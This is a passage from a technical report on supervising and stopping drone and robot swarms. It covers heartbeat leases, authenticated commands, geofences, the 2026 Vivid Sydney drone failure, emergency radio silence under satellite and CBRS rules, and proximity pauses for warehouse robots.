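A lease is permission to act that lapses after a set time unless a heartbeat renews it. A heartbeat is a signal sent at regular intervals to show that the link to the supervisor works. A drone with a lease keeps flying only while heartbeats arrive, whereas a drone that relies on a broadcast or a relay keeps flying unless a stop command reaches it. Some spectrum rules apply the idea of a lease to radio transmitters.

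For the search drones, the orchestrator could broadcast one heartbeat to the whole swarm every second. Each drone restarts a timer whenever it receives one. If the timer runs out, the drone begins to stop. The conductor can stop the swarm by ending the heartbeats, and the drones also stop if her transmitter breaks.

With a 3-second lease, a drone that loses contact while flying at 10 metres per second travels up to 30 metres before it begins to stop. Braking at 5 metres per second squared takes another 10 metres. A short lease can also lapse after a few missed heartbeats when nothing else is wrong. If heartbeats are sent every second and each is independently lost with probability 0.05, a false lapse begins whenever one heartbeat arrives and the next three do not. The probability of this is 0.95 × 0.05³ per drone per second, so a swarm of 1,000 drones would have about 430 false lapses an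 hour. A 6-second lease lapses only after six misses in a row, which reduces the figure to about 0.05 an hour, or one every 19 hours.

| Length of lease | Distance flown before stopping begins | False lapses per hour, 1,000 drones |
|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | up to 30 metres | about 430 |
| 4 seconds | up to 40 metres | about 21 |
| 5 seconds | up to 50 metres | about 1 |
| 6 seconds | up to 60 metres | about 0.05 |

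Each extra second adds 10 metres of flight and cuts false lapses by a factor of 20. Going from three seconds to four prevents about 400 false lapses an hour, but going from five to six prevents about one.

The effect of a false lapse depends on what the drone does next. If it lands and waits for a deliberate restart, a 3-second lease would ground nearly a fifth of the swarm within half an hour. If it hovers until the next heartbeat, it usually loses only about a second. Designers can combine the two by making a drone hover after three seconds without a heartbeat and land after six. The swarm then has about 430 brief pauses an hour but only one unnecessary landing every 19 hours.

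Another option is to send heartbeats more often. At five per second, six misses in a row take 1.2 seconds, so a drone that loses contact flies 12 metres instead of 60. The calculated rate is about 0.3 false lapses an hour, but the actual rate would probably be higher because heartbeats a fifth of a second apart are likely to be lost to the same burst of interference.

The figures in the table assume that misses are independent, as the calculation for repeated broadcasts did. A seven-second burst of interference would make all 1,000 of the 6-second leases lapse together. One such burst a day would cause 1,000 lapses a day, compared with about one if misses were independent.

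A lease gives the conductor some knowledge about drones she cannot contact. If she ends the heartbeats at noon and the lease is six seconds long, every drone with a working timer will have begun to stop by six seconds past noon. She infers this from the design rather than observing it. A drone whose software has frozen may fly on, and a drone that has begun to stop may still come down in a bad place. To know the state of the whole swarm, she needs both the lease and the drones' replies.

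The heartbeat also has to depend on the condition the designers want to check, such as whether the conductor is present. If the orchestrator sends heartbeats automatically, the drones will keep flying even if she faints. The orchestrator could instead prompt her every few minutes to confirm that she is present, and stop sending heartbeats if she does not respond.

Drones can relay heartbeats to a neighbour behind a hill, which prevents many leases from lapsing just because the signal was blocked. The lease must then run from when the orchestrator sent the heartbeat, not when it arrived. Otherwise, drones that pass old heartbeats around could keep one another flying after the orchestrator has stopped sending them.

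### Forged and repeated messages

Anyone with a suitable transmitter can send a radio message to a drone. If the drones acted on every message they received, a prankster could send a stop message and ground them during a rescue, or an attacker could send heartbeats to keep them flying after the conductor had ended the lease.

The drones therefore need to authenticate each message by checking that it came from the orchestrator and that nobody has altered it. One method uses a secret key that the orchestrator and all the drones share. The orchestrator calculates a short code from the message and the key, and each drone repeats the calculation to see whether the codes match. But someone who recovers one crashed drone may be able to extract the key and forge commands to the other 999. Digital signatures avoid this risk. The orchestrator signs each message with a private key that never leaves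 the ground station, and the drones carry only a public key, which can check signatures but not produce them. Who should control the private key depends on who may order a stop.

Signatures are especially useful when drones relay commands to one another. A faulty or captured drone could still fail to pass a command on, but it could not change "land" to "resume" without invalidating the signature.

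An attacker could record a genuine stop command and replay it later, when its signature would still be valid. Replaying an old command to resume could be worse, because drones might start their motors next to the ground crew. The restart numbers described earlier let drones ignore commands from before the latest restart. To block replays of more recent commands too, the orchestrator can number every signed message, and each drone accepts only messages numbered higher than the last one it accepted. The drone has to keep that last number in permanent memory, or it would accept old messages again after losing power.

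Numbering heartbeats does not fully protect them, because an attacker could block new ones, store them, and release them slowly. The drones would not have received those numbers before, so they would accept the heartbeats and keep flying after the conductor had stopped sending. Each heartbeat therefore also needs a signed time, which the drone compares with its own clock. An ordinary quartz clock that the crew sets before take-off drifts by far less than a second during a half-hour flight.

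Authentication can also block a genuine stop. If a faulty update leaves a drone with the wrong public key, the drone will reject the conductor's commands. If heartbeats use the same key, the drone rejects those too, so it never receives a lease and does not take off.

Jamming means drowning out a radio channel with a stronger signal. A jammer can block every copy of a broadcast, and it can block a relay too if the drones send messages to one another on the same frequencies. But it also blocks the heartbeats, so the leases lapse and the drones stop within seconds. To keep them flying, the attacker would have to produce valid new heartbeats, which is much harder than making noise.

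Anyone with a jammer can ground a swarm that lands when it loses contact. For search drones with safe places to land, that risk is usually better than 1,000 aircraft that nobody can stop. Military designers who expect jamming may want their drones to carry on without contact, but they then lose this way of stopping them.

### What a unit does when the link fails

Lost-link behaviour is what a unit is programmed to do when it loses contact with its supervisor. Australia's Civil Aviation Safety Authority required, among other conditions, "appropriate failsafe functionality" for a lost data link when it allowed the Docklands operator to fly many drones at once. The condition, as the ATSB lists it, does not specify a manoeuvre.

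A drone that loses its link may hover for ten seconds in case the link comes back, then fly to a landing place and descend. If the link returns during the last few metres, finishing the landing is usually safer than climbing back among the other drones.

Choosing where to land is harder. In *A Mass Drone Failure in Australia Actually Shows How They Work* (2026), Luis Mejias and Jonathan Roberts divide an automatic emergency landing into finding possible sites, choosing the one with the lowest risk, and getting there, perhaps with a fault on board. They note that the safest site is not always the closest.

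A program that works for one drone may also be dangerous for a thousand. The Docklands drones could return automatically to their launch site, but the ATSB notes that this option suited only single drones or small groups. If the whole swarm had returned at once, many drones would probably have collided. Losing a shared radio channel can trigger such a mass return. Designers can reduce the risk by giving each drone its own return height, delay and landing spot before take-off, so that the drones can stay apart without communicating.

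### Geofences and flight termination

A geofence is a boundary in a drone's memory that triggers an automatic response when the drone crosses it. At Docklands, the pilot drew a polygon of satellite coordinates around the show area and uploaded it to every drone. A drone that crossed the line would turn back by itself, and if it failed to get back inside, it would shut off its motors and fall. At least 11 drones crossed the line that evening.

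A geofence needs no radio link to the conductor, but it needs an accurate position. If a drone's position reading is wrong by 30 metres, its boundary is in effect 30 metres out of place. A geofence also doesn't stop a drone that misbehaves inside it. It complements a lease because a drone 20 metres inside the boundary and flying towards it will reach it before a 6-second lease lapses.

A drone that loses power at the boundary keeps moving forward as it falls, and the wind carries it further. Operators therefore keep the public out of an exclusion zone beyond the geofence. The Docklands operator's table required a zone of about 24 metres for drones at a height of 30 metres, and 70 metres for drones at 122 metres. The ATSB estimated that the pilot had left only 47 to 54 metres between the geofence and a public jetty. The table assumed wind within the drones' limit. The ATSB calculated that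 the show would have needed more than 100 metres in wind at twice that limit.

Lease timers, lost-link programs and geofences usually run on the drone's main computer, so one fault may disable all of them. In January 2021, a camera drone over Cockle Bay in Sydney accelerated away from its pilot and stopped responding to the controls, Australian Aviation reported. It broke glass, which slightly injured a person indoors, and then came to rest on a balcony.

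Independent flight termination is meant for cases like this. A separate device with its own receiver and battery cuts the motors, whatever the main computer is doing. At Docklands, the copilot took over one runaway drone with a hand controller and used the controller's kill switch to shut down the drone's motors. The crew could link this controller to selected drones or to the whole group, so flipping the switch with the wrong setting could have dropped every drone in the air. A kill switch is fully independent only if its signal reaches the motors without passing through the flight computer.

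If the ordinary stop fails on one drone in 1,000, the separate device fails on one in 100, and the failures are independent, both fail on one drone in 100,000. A shared battery or antenna would make a double failure more likely. The device may also go off by mistake. If that happens once per 100,000 flying hours on each drone, a swarm of 1,000 will lose a drone about every 100 hours. For this reason, designers usually reserve termination for drones that have not responded to any gentler command.

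### The Vivid Sydney failure

On the evening of 25 May 2026, about 1,000 drones were performing a light show over Cockle Bay for the Vivid Sydney festival when some began to leave the formation and come down. The operator, the British company Skymagic, said that 89 had landed in the water, according to *Nearly 100 drones crash into Sydney Harbour as light show malfunctions* (Clarke, 2026). However, *Vivid Sydney drone shows cancelled after Cockle Bay crash sends drones falling* (Cove) reported that six of the 89 came down on boardwalks and a bridge. Nobody was hurt, and the organisers cancelled the remaining drone shows.

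Skymagic blamed "an unforeseen change in the radio frequency environment occurring after take-off", in a statement that DroneXL (2026) quoted. The company said this made the drones' positions less accurate, and that a number of them responded with automatic failsafe landings. It did not think the interference was deliberate.

According to a company statement in Bored Panda's *Sydney Drone Show Disaster Caught On Video As Nearly 90 Drones Plummet*, the pilots immediately sent a stop command, "rendering the fleet stationary in the air", assessed the situation, and then ordered the unaffected drones to return home. In this report's terms, the stop command was a pause. *Drone Shows Look Simple. They Are Not* (Tomlin, 2026) quotes an anonymous witness who also described drones that flashed, froze for about five minutes and then flew back.

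If this account is right, the interference did not block the command channel completely, because a command reached the roughly 900 drones that later came home. The drones that fell may have had a different problem. Light-show drones fly too close together to rely on ordinary satellite positioning alone. The Docklands drones, which flew about 1.5 metres apart, used corrections from a fixed receiver on the ground to reduce their position error from several metres to centimetres. If Skymagic's drones relied on a similar signal, interference with it could have left some of them without an accurate position but still able to receive commands, though this is conjecture. The ATSB (2026) lists the accident under both data links and collisions with terrain, and it expected to complete its investigation in the last quarter of 2026. Until then, the operator's account is the main evidence for the radio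 explanation.

Landing on the spot is a reasonable response for a drone that has lost its precise position, because hovering or flying home could take it into its neighbours, but the area underneath must be empty. Australian Aviation's *Vivid Sydney drone show on ice after 89 plunge into Darling Harbour* quotes Skymagic as saying that no drone had left the safety boundary, and a festival spokesperson told SBS News that, to their knowledge, none had landed outside the exclusion zone. But a harbour worker described hearing drones smash onto a concrete marina from perhaps 10 to 20 metres away, which means that either he was too close to a marina inside the zone or the drones landed outside it.

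## Emergency silence: making units stop transmitting

A landed drone usually keeps its radio on to relay the stop command, but sometimes the transmissions are the problem. Emergency silence is a single command that makes all units stop transmitting or producing output, whether or not they also stop moving. The phrase is a descriptive label, not an established term, though satellite regulations call much the same thing "cessation of emissions".

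Silencing a unit and stopping it are separate controls. A satellite keeps orbiting after its transmitter goes off, and a muted drone can keep flying. The receiver stays on during silence so that the unit can pick up the order to transmit again.

### Reasons to silence a swarm

One reason to stop units transmitting is harmful interference, meaning radio signals that disrupt someone else's. A rescue helicopter crew arriving over the flooded valley might be unable to hear the boat crews on the radio because of the drones' signals. Landing the drones would not solve this if they kept transmitting from the ground.

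Another reason to silence units is that they may be spreading a bad instruction. Silence helps only if the instruction spreads slowly. In the relay described earlier, with five rounds a second, a message reaches all 1,000 drones in about 3.4 seconds, before anyone could react. If each drone instead passes the error to one other drone every ten seconds, about 64 drones have it after a minute, and silencing the swarm then protects the other 936. The conductor still has to send a correction directly to each of the 64, because muted drones cannot pass it on. Cutting the channel between AI agents also stops a bad instruction from spreading.

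The output may also be sound or messages to the public. If drones' loudspeakers are directing residents to a bridge that has since collapsed, every repetition may send someone there. Rescuers may also want quiet to listen for voices under rubble. Propellers are loud, so the drones then have to land or move away as well as mute their loudspeakers. A conductor therefore needs separate settings for radio, sound and public messages.

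### Satellites

International law already requires this kind of control for satellites. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) maintains the Radio Regulations, a treaty on the use of radio. The first provision of Article 22, *Space services*, requires satellites to carry devices that ensure "immediate cessation of their radio emissions by telecommand" whenever the Regulations require it. A telecommand is an order sent by radio, normally from the ground.

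The International Amateur Radio Union (IARU, 2019) also appeals to operators' self-interest. An operator who suffers interference wants the other station off the air quickly, and other operators will want the same when his station interferes with theirs. The union recommends that the remote control be independent of all other systems. A drone's transmitter could likewise have its own cut-off switch, just as flight termination has a separate device.

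In the circular *Cessation of emissions* (2003), the ITU warned that some satellite designs might not systematically include the shut-off, and reminded operators that the treaty requires it.

*Cessation of emissions*, a rule in the US Code of Federal Regulations, allows transmissions to be ended by a ground command, a timer or the battery running out, as long as the method is certain to end them. A command can work within seconds but needs a working receiver and a ground station in range. Waiting for the battery to run out requires neither but may take much too long. With a timer that the ground station keeps renewing, the transmitter shuts off once the renewals stop and the timer expires.

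### Moving thousands of radios off a frequency

The Citizens Broadband Radio Service (CBRS) lets US businesses and internet providers run fixed radios between 3550 and 3700 megahertz, a band they share with naval radar. RED Technologies' *CBRS by the Numbers* (2025) counted 423,016 radios on 30 September 2025. The US government's spectrum agency, NTIA (2024), reported that about half of the radios active in July 2024 were in counties affected by radar protection areas.

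Central computer systems control which radios may transmit, and sensors detect radar. Under eCFR's *Citizens Broadband Radio Service* (2015), once a sensor reports a signal, a central system has 300 seconds to confirm that affected radios have suspended operation or moved to a free frequency. Each radio must carry out an instruction within 60 seconds. An older text in the Code of Federal Regulations allowed only 60 seconds for the whole process. Radios have to leave only the channels that the radar occupies, according to *zkSAS* (2026), a paper on verifiable spectrum management.

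The heartbeat arrangement comes from an industry protocol, the Wireless Innovation Forum's *SAS to CBSD Technical Specification* (2016), which the Forum has since revised several times. It works as follows:

1. A radio registers and requests a grant, which names a channel and a maximum power. It stays silent for now.
2. The radio sends a heartbeat over the internet. If the central system approves, its reply sets a time until which the radio may transmit.
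3. The radio keeps sending heartbeats. Each reply can renew the permission, suspend the grant or terminate it.
4. If the permission expires without a reply, the radio must stop transmitting within 60 seconds.

This is a lease, but the central system only replies to messages from the radio. A suspension is like a pause, because the radio keeps its grant and may transmit again after a favourable reply. After a termination, the radio needs a new grant.

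Permission usually lasts 240 seconds, according to *A Comprehensive Survey of Spectrum Sharing Schemes* (2022). If a radio renews its permission just before the sensor reports a radar and then loses its internet connection, the permission runs out after 240 seconds. The radio then has 60 seconds to stop transmitting, so it must be silent after 300 seconds, exactly the limit. With a working connection and a heartbeat every 60 seconds, it can receive the suspension within a minute and be silent within two.

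More frequent heartbeats shorten the delay but increase the load on the central systems. *A Study of Timing Constraints and SAS Overload in the CBRS Band* (Sahoo, El Ouni and Shenoy) examines how the interval affects the deadline. RED Technologies counted about 1.26 million grants, and each active grant has its own heartbeat. At one heartbeat a minute for each grant, the central systems would have to answer some 21,000 a second.

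Radios outside the radar protection areas need less supervision. Google, which runs one of the central systems, extended their permission from 4 minutes to 6 hours and suggested a heartbeat every 30 minutes. This lets them keep transmitting when their internet connection fails, but it also slows a nationwide shut-off. The rules in the eCFR allow the president to order the radios to stop transmitting, and the central systems must pass on that order as soon as technically possible. If the order is sent only in heartbeat replies, some radios will not receive it for half an hour, and one with a broken connection could transmit for another six hours.

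### When sensors fail in a storm

A CBRS sensor that cannot determine whether a radar is active must respond as if one were. A power failure at the sensor can therefore silence radios even when no ship is near.

In July 2026, as Tropical Storm Bertha threatened the coasts of Alabama and the Florida Panhandle, Federated Wireless, which runs one of the central systems, asked the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) for an emergency waiver. It warned that power cuts at its sensors could affect about 60,000 radios and disconnect millions of customers, some of whom would need the service to follow news of the storm or to restore water and electricity. The FCC's *Expedited Request for Emergency Waiver* (2026) describes the request and grants it. The figures come from Federated, which had a commercial interest in keeping the service running.

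Federated could treat the areas as free of radar while the sensors were cut off, but only until 6 August unless it obtained an extension. In return, it had to activate the protection immediately if the FCC, NTIA or the military told it to, so people took over part of the sensors' job. The FCC cited 16 similar waivers since September 2022, which suggests that the automatic rule works poorly when one storm disables many sensors together. A drone swarm that goes silent whenever a sensor fails would need a similar exception, and someone with the authority to grant it quickly.

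### What silence costs a moving swarm

Drones that coordinate by radio lose track of one another's positions as soon as they go silent, so they could collide. CBRS radios don't have this risk because they are fixed stations.

A drone can briefly predict a silent neighbour's position by assuming that the neighbour keeps the same speed and direction. If the neighbour instead turns or brakes at a metres per second squared, the prediction is wrong by ½at² metres t seconds after its last message. At 5 metres per second squared, the error is 2.5 metres after one second and 10 metres after two. Two drones flying side by side 20 metres apart could therefore collide two seconds after their last messages if each turns towards the other. Drones that can detect their neighbours with cameras or radar are much safer.

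When the drones go silent, the conductor loses the reports that would confirm they have stopped moving. She can still tell that any drone she hears has not obeyed the order to go silent, but she cannot infer from a drone's silence that it has stopped moving.

Spreading the order to fall silent requires transmissions. If the drones relay it to one another, a drone that falls silent on receipt can't pass it on to the others, so the order should include a starting time. If the relay takes 3.4 seconds, the order could set the silence to begin 5 seconds after it is sent. A relay across the 62 hops of the earlier grid, at 0.2 seconds per hop, takes 12.4 seconds and needs a later start.

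### Silence first or hold position first

In the earlier rescue helicopter example, the 1,000 drones are flying at 10 metres per second, 20 metres apart, and each misses any given broadcast with probability 0.05. The conductor wants them to stop transmitting and stop moving.

If she orders silence first, about 950 drones stop transmitting almost at once. She can hear the other 50 and repeat the order until they stop too, so the helicopter crew soon has a clear channel. If she then waits five seconds before ordering the drones to hold position, they fly 50 metres without receiving their neighbours' positions and need another 10 metres to brake. About 50 drones miss that command too, and because they are silent, she cannot tell which ones. She can repeat it, but nobody can confirm that it worked. A drone that flies on through others hovering 20 metres apart reaches the next one every two seconds.

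If she first orders the drones to hold position, they brake within two seconds and report. The replies take about two more seconds, and she can then resend the command to any drones that have not answered. After perhaps ten seconds she knows the state of nearly all of them and orders silence. Their last reported positions remain useful because they are hovering. But the helicopter crew endures ten more seconds of interference. If that interference also blocks the drones' replies, she could wait much longer, so she needs a deadline after which she orders silence anyway.

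| | Silence first | Hold position first |
|---|---|---|
| Clear radio channel | Almost at once | After about 10 seconds |
| Flight without neighbours' positions | About 60 metres, further if a drone misses the hold command | Little or none, except for drones that missed the hold command |
| Confirmation that drones have stopped | None until they transmit again | From nearly all drones |

Holding the drones before silencing them is usually better when ten more seconds of transmission would do little harm. Silence should come first when each second of output is dangerous, or when the drones can keep apart without radio. If an error doubles every ten seconds, holding first would let it spread from about 64 drones to about 128. She can mute the loudspeakers at once because the drones do not use them to coordinate.

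A combined command avoids much of the trade-off. Each drone brakes, sends one report in its assigned turn and then goes silent. The whole sequence takes about four seconds. A drone that misses the command keeps moving and transmitting, so the conductor can identify it by its signals.

When the first hovering drone runs low on battery and leaves for home, it will fly through the group without transmitting its position. The operator has to lift the silence before then or give the drones departure routes that do not cross.

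### Partial silence

Partial silence mutes messages between units but keeps one channel open for status reports and commands. CBRS is a working example, though its radios do not coordinate with one another. A radio with a suspended grant must stop transmitting in the band, but under the Wireless Innovation Forum's specification it keeps sending heartbeats over the internet, so the central system stays in contact with it.

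A drone has no cable, so it needs a second radio channel that does not cause the same interference. If each of the 1,000 drones normally broadcasts its position five times a second, the swarm sends 5,000 messages a second. One status report from each drone every ten seconds comes to 100 messages a second, 98 per cent fewer.

These reports are too infrequent to prevent collisions. After ten seconds, a drone can be up to 100 metres from its reported position if it is moving at 10 metres per second, or up to 10 metres at 1 metre per second. Drones without sensors for avoiding one another should therefore hover, or fly slowly at heights assigned before take-off.

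They must also hold their positions without help from their neighbours. If they use a ground transmitter for precise positioning, as at Docklands, the silence order should not switch it off. The orchestrator must keep sending heartbeats, or the leases will lapse and the drones will begin to land, although the conductor asked only for silence.

In normal operation, a drone that receives no signal from a neighbour may classify it as failed and take over its search area. During an ordered silence, 1,000 drones could classify one another as failed at once. The order therefore has to suspend these takeovers and any rule for replacing a silent squad leader. Each drone also needs its own landing place, as it would after losing its link.

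Muting has less effect on drones that coordinate by sight, because they can keep flocking without messages. A wrong turn can also keep spreading as each drone follows its neighbours, and the conductor has to change how the drones move to stop it.

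## Pausing when a person or another machine comes near

Many collisions happen too fast for a conductor to prevent. If a worker steps out in front of a warehouse robot travelling at 1.5 metres per second, and the conductor takes two seconds to notice and press pause, the robot covers 3 metres before the command leaves her station. Units therefore also need a proximity pause, a rule that makes a unit slow or halt by itself when a person or object comes within a set distance.

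Engineers calculate this distance for factory robots by a method called speed and separation monitoring. ISO (2016) set out the method in ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for robots that share a workspace with people. ISO (2025) has since moved most of the specification's requirements into ISO 10218-2, the standard for industrial robot applications. That standard excludes airborne robots and the travel of robots on mobile platforms. ISO (2023) covers driverless trucks and autonomous mobile robots in a separate standard, ISO 3691-4. But the calculation works for any machine that can brake, and ISO notes that the specification's principles can be useful in other areas of robotics.

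### The protective distance

The protective distance is the smallest gap at which a robot can still stop before it reaches a person who keeps walking towards it. Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring*, give the specification's formula:

Sp = Sh + Sr + Ss + C + Zd + Zr

Sp is the protective distance. Sh is how far the person moves while the robot reacts and brakes, Sr is how far the robot travels before it starts to brake, and Ss is its braking distance. C allows for how far a hand or foot can reach into the sensing field before the sensors detect it, Zd for uncertainty in the person's measured position, and Zr for uncertainty in the robot's own position.

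Suppose a person walks at vh = 1.6 metres per second, the value the specification uses when nobody measures her speed, and a robot drives towards her at vr = 1.5 metres per second. The robot's reaction time Tr is 0.1 seconds, and it brakes at a = 3 metres per second squared, so its braking time Ts is 0.5 seconds. The allowances add up to 0.2 metres.

| Term | Calculation | Robot at 1.5 m/s | Robot at 3 m/s |
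|---|---|---|---|
| Sh | vh × (Tr + Ts) | 0.96 m | 1.76 m |
| Sr | vr × Tr | 0.15 m | 0.30 m |
| Ss | vr²/2a | 0.375 m | 1.50 m |
| C + Zd + Zr | Assumed | 0.20 m | 0.20 m |
| Sp | Sum | about 1.69 m | 3.76 m |

At the lower speed, the person's walking accounts for more than half of the protective distance. Doubling the robot's speed doubles its braking time and quadruples its braking distance, so the protective distance more than doubles.

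*Safe physical HRI* (2019) explains that the distance applies to every hazardous moving part. For a robot carrying a wide shelf, the distance starts at the edge of the shelf.

The calculated distance is only as accurate as the braking figures. Escaida Navarro, Mühlbacher-Karrer and colleagues (2021), in *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics*, calculate 0.236 metres, before allowances for sensing, for a robot arm that moves at 5 metres per second and stops in 0.1 seconds and 0.05 metres. But a machine that brakes steadily from that speed in 0.1 seconds travels 0.25 metres, which would bring the total to about 0.44 metres. An installer should measure the stopping distance at full speed and with the heaviest load.

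One person can hold up several robots in a swarm. If the floor has ρ robots per square metre, a circle of radius Sp around the person contains ρπSp² of them on average. At 0.2 robots per square metre, that is about 1.8 robots at the lower speed and 8.9 at the higher one. Doubling the speed holds up about five times as many robots. The calculation treats every robot in the circle as driving towards the person, so it overestimates the number held up.

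Faster robots may get less done. Suppose 100 robots and ten people are spread at random over 500 square metres, and each robot halts whenever a person is within its protective distance. At 1.5 metres per second, about 16 per cent of the robots are halted at any moment, and the average speed of all 100 robots is 1.25 metres per second. At 3 metres per second, about 61 per cent are halted and the average falls to 1.18 metres per second.

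### Slowing down instead of halting

A robot can slow down when a person comes near instead of stopping immediately. *A Safety-Aware Kinodynamic Architecture for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) describes a common arrangement with three zones. The robot drives at full speed while the person is in the green zone, slows down when she enters the yellow zone, and stops when she enters the red zone.

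*Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) turns the protective distance into a speed limit that changes continuously. If the current gap is S and the allowances total A, solving the distance formula for the robot's speed gives:

v = √(vh² + (aTr)² + 2a(S − A)) − aTr − vh

For the example robot, the limit is 1.5 metres per second at a gap of 1.69 metres, 0.83 at 1 metre and 0.21 at half a metre. It reaches zero at 0.36 metres, which covers the allowances and the distance a person walks during the reaction time. At the density used earlier, one person slows about 1.8 robots on average but rarely stops one completely, because a circle with a radius of 0.36 metres contains only 0.08 robots on average. The limit applies only to movement towards the person, so a robot may drive away faster.

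The same standards allow a robot to touch a person if the contact transfers little enough energy, a method called power and force limiting. The method suits light robot arms. A warehouse robot and its shelf, with a combined weight of 500 kilograms, have about 560 joules of kinetic energy at 1.5 metres per second, as much as the same weight dropped from 11 centimetres, so a loaded robot needs to keep its distance from people.

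The sensors must detect a person beyond the protective distance. Himmelsbach and colleagues mention a robot skin that detects objects only 2 to 5 centimetres away, which is far too late for a travelling robot. In their own tests, thermal cameras detected a person up to 4 metres away. That range is ample when the robot travels at 1.5 metres per second, but at 3 metres per second it exceeds the protective distance by only 24 centimetres. In factories, external systems monitor the robot's work area, according to Marvel and Norcross (2016) in *Implementing Speed and Separation Monitoring in Collaborative Robot Workcells*. Warehouse operators can mount cameras on the ceiling, but robots on a farm or in a collapsed building have to carry their own sensors.

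### Telling people from machines

Himmelsbach and colleagues report that existing monitoring systems do not distinguish people from machines, so a robot arm slows down for a delivery cart as if it were a person. One cart delays the arm only a little, but in a dense swarm the same behaviour would stop most of the robots. If robots were placed at random at a density of 0.2 per square metre, about 83 per cent of them would have another robot within 1.69 metres, and all of these would stand still if robots halted for one another at that distance as they do for people.

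Robots can keep a shorter distance from each other because each can report its speed and brake for the other. Two of the example robots approaching head-on need 2 × (0.15 + 0.375) + 0.2 = 1.25 metres. A robot following another at the same speed needs only 0.35 metres, if the one in front brakes no harder than the one behind. If a collision could stop the front robot instantly, the gap should be about 0.73 metres.

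Himmelsbach and colleagues propose smaller distances for machines than for people, arguing that hitting a machine risks only money. Those distances are too small if the machine carries a load that could topple onto someone, or if a worker is walking behind it. Their thermal images also show that clothing weakens the heat signal. A robot should therefore treat an object as a person unless it has positive evidence that it is a machine, such as an authenticated radio message giving its position.

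### Amazon's vest

People can also wear a device that signals their presence. In many Amazon warehouses, robots carry shelves around a fenced area that people do not normally enter. If an item falls off a shelf, a technician has to walk in and pick it up. According to Amazon, Gregory Moss, a worker at a Californian warehouse, puts on a vest and activates an "access path" before entering. Robots then slow down or reroute to avoid the area, and any that still come too close to him stop. On his shift, 25 to 30 people wear the vest.

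Amazon began introducing the vest in 2018, according to HRM Online's *A new device communicates with other robots to keep workers safe*. Brad Porter, then a vice-president at Amazon Robotics, said robots could detect a wearer from farther away and plan a route around the person, without the worker having to mark out an area first. Early detection matters as much for keeping the robots moving as for protecting the worker, since a robot that changes its route 20 metres away does not have to halt. TechCrunch reported that the company had equipped more than 25 sites in about a year and that the vest worked alongside the robots' own obstacle detection.

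The second system is essential because the vest system receives no signal either when the floor is empty or when someone's vest has a flat battery. Designers could reduce the danger by making the entrance gate open only for a working vest, and by halting nearby robots if an admitted vest's signal disappears.

Amazon explains what the vest is for but gives no stopping distances, injury figures or measurements of lost work, so its account doesn't show how well the vest performs. Overall injury rates would not show this either, because they also include strains from lifting and falls elsewhere in the building. A better test would compare how often robots came within the protective distance of technicians who wore the vest and of those who did not.

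Amazon's newer Proteus robot works outside the fences. Amazon says its older robots follow floor markers along paths chosen by a central controller, while Proteus navigates with its own sensors and stops quickly when a person, cart or other robot comes too close. It can respond to a person who isn't wearing a vest, but only once that person is within sensor range.

### Starting again

A robot that halts when a person is 1.69 metres away should resume only when the person is farther away, perhaps at 2.2 metres. If both distances were the same, small measurement errors would put a person standing near the line alternately inside and outside it, and the robot would jerk forward and halt several times a second. Engineers call this use of a larger resuming distance hysteresis.

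Separate thresholds keep the robot waiting only slightly longer than a single threshold does. If the person walks straight past the halted robot at 1.6 metres per second, the wait rises from 2.1 seconds to 2.4.

A program can also fail if it recalculates the protective distance from the robot's current speed. Once the robot has stopped, its speed is zero and the formula gives only 0.36 metres. If the software then treats the path as clear and accelerates the robot to full speed, the robot drives at the person. The software must either calculate the distance required for resuming from the speed the robot is about to reach or enforce the continuous speed limit.

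Under the standard for driverless trucks, whether a truck may restart automatically depends on where it is operating. An extract reproduced by TÜV Rheinland (2021) has columns for the clearance around the truck, its maximum speed, whether it is detecting people, and whether it may restart automatically.

### How pauses spread

Suppose a robot passes along a warehouse aisle every four seconds, and a worker stands in the aisle for a minute. Fifteen robots queue up behind her. When she leaves, they set off at two-second intervals while new ones keep arriving every four seconds, so the queue takes another minute to clear. The one-minute pause has delayed 30 robots, although perhaps only one of them came near the worker.

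The queue may also block other traffic. If each waiting robot takes up 1.25 metres and a junction lies 10 metres behind the worker, the queue reaches the junction when the eighth robot joins it, after about half a minute. Robots crossing there then halt too, and new queues form in aisles where nobody is walking.

Sending the robots down a neighbouring aisle helps if that aisle has room. If it already carries one robot every four seconds, the diverted traffic raises this to one every two seconds, which is the most the aisle can handle in this example. The orchestrator should therefore divert only some of the robots and hold the others further back, where they do not block a junction.

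### Deadlock and right of way

In a deadlock, every unit in a ring waits for the next one to move. For example, four robots enter a crossing from four sides, and each halts with its front in the path of the robot on its left. Each robot's sensor correctly detects an obstacle, so all four would wait forever.

Proximity pauses can cause deadlocks even when nothing blocks the way. If two robots stop 1 metre apart and each must pause when another is within 1.25 metres, neither is allowed to move, even if their routes lead in opposite directions.

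A right-of-way rule decides which of two robots goes first. For example, the robot with the lower number could go while the other stands still. Because only one robot is moving, it needs 0.73 metres to stop, rather than the 1.25 metres needed when two robots approach each other, and it can drive slowly through the gap. But a robot with a high number could wait a very long time at a busy junction, so its priority should rise the longer it waits. The rule should apply only between robots, never between a robot and a person.

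The robot with the right of way may have stopped for a person, in which case the others would wait for a robot that cannot move. If it has not moved for a few seconds, the right of way should pass to another robot whose route is clear.

Robots without a shared numbering system can each wait a random time before restarting. If two robots both wait five seconds, they start together and halt again. If each picks one of ten delays at random, they pick the same one 10 per cent of the time, and do so three times in a row 0.1 per cent of the time.

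Preventing the ring from forming is better still. Drivers in many cities may not enter a marked junction until their exit is clear, and robots can follow the same rule by reserving both the junction and the space beyond it. This leaves junctions empty a little more often, which reduces capacity somewhat.

The orchestrator can find the remaining deadlocks by recording which robot each halted robot is waiting for. If A waits for B, B for C and C for A, the three are deadlocked and the orchestrator should order one of them to back out. If the chain of waiting robots ends at one that has halted for a person, there is no deadlock. The queue should wait until the person leaves, because forcing a robot to move would be dangerous.

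### Warning the other units

A robot that detects a hazard can warn others before they reach it. *Collective Conditioned Reflex* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) tested a learned version of this idea, modelled on schools of fish fleeing a predator.

Each simulated robot uses its last command to predict its next state, including its position and speed. Its emergency score is the squared difference between the predicted and actual states. A robot that predicted it would move a metre forward but hit something gets a high score, which it shares with robots in radio range.

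The robots learn by reinforcement learning, meaning trial and error guided by numerical rewards. The method adds a reward for robot i based on each other robot j:

R = λ × (Ej − Ei) × h / (1 + d)

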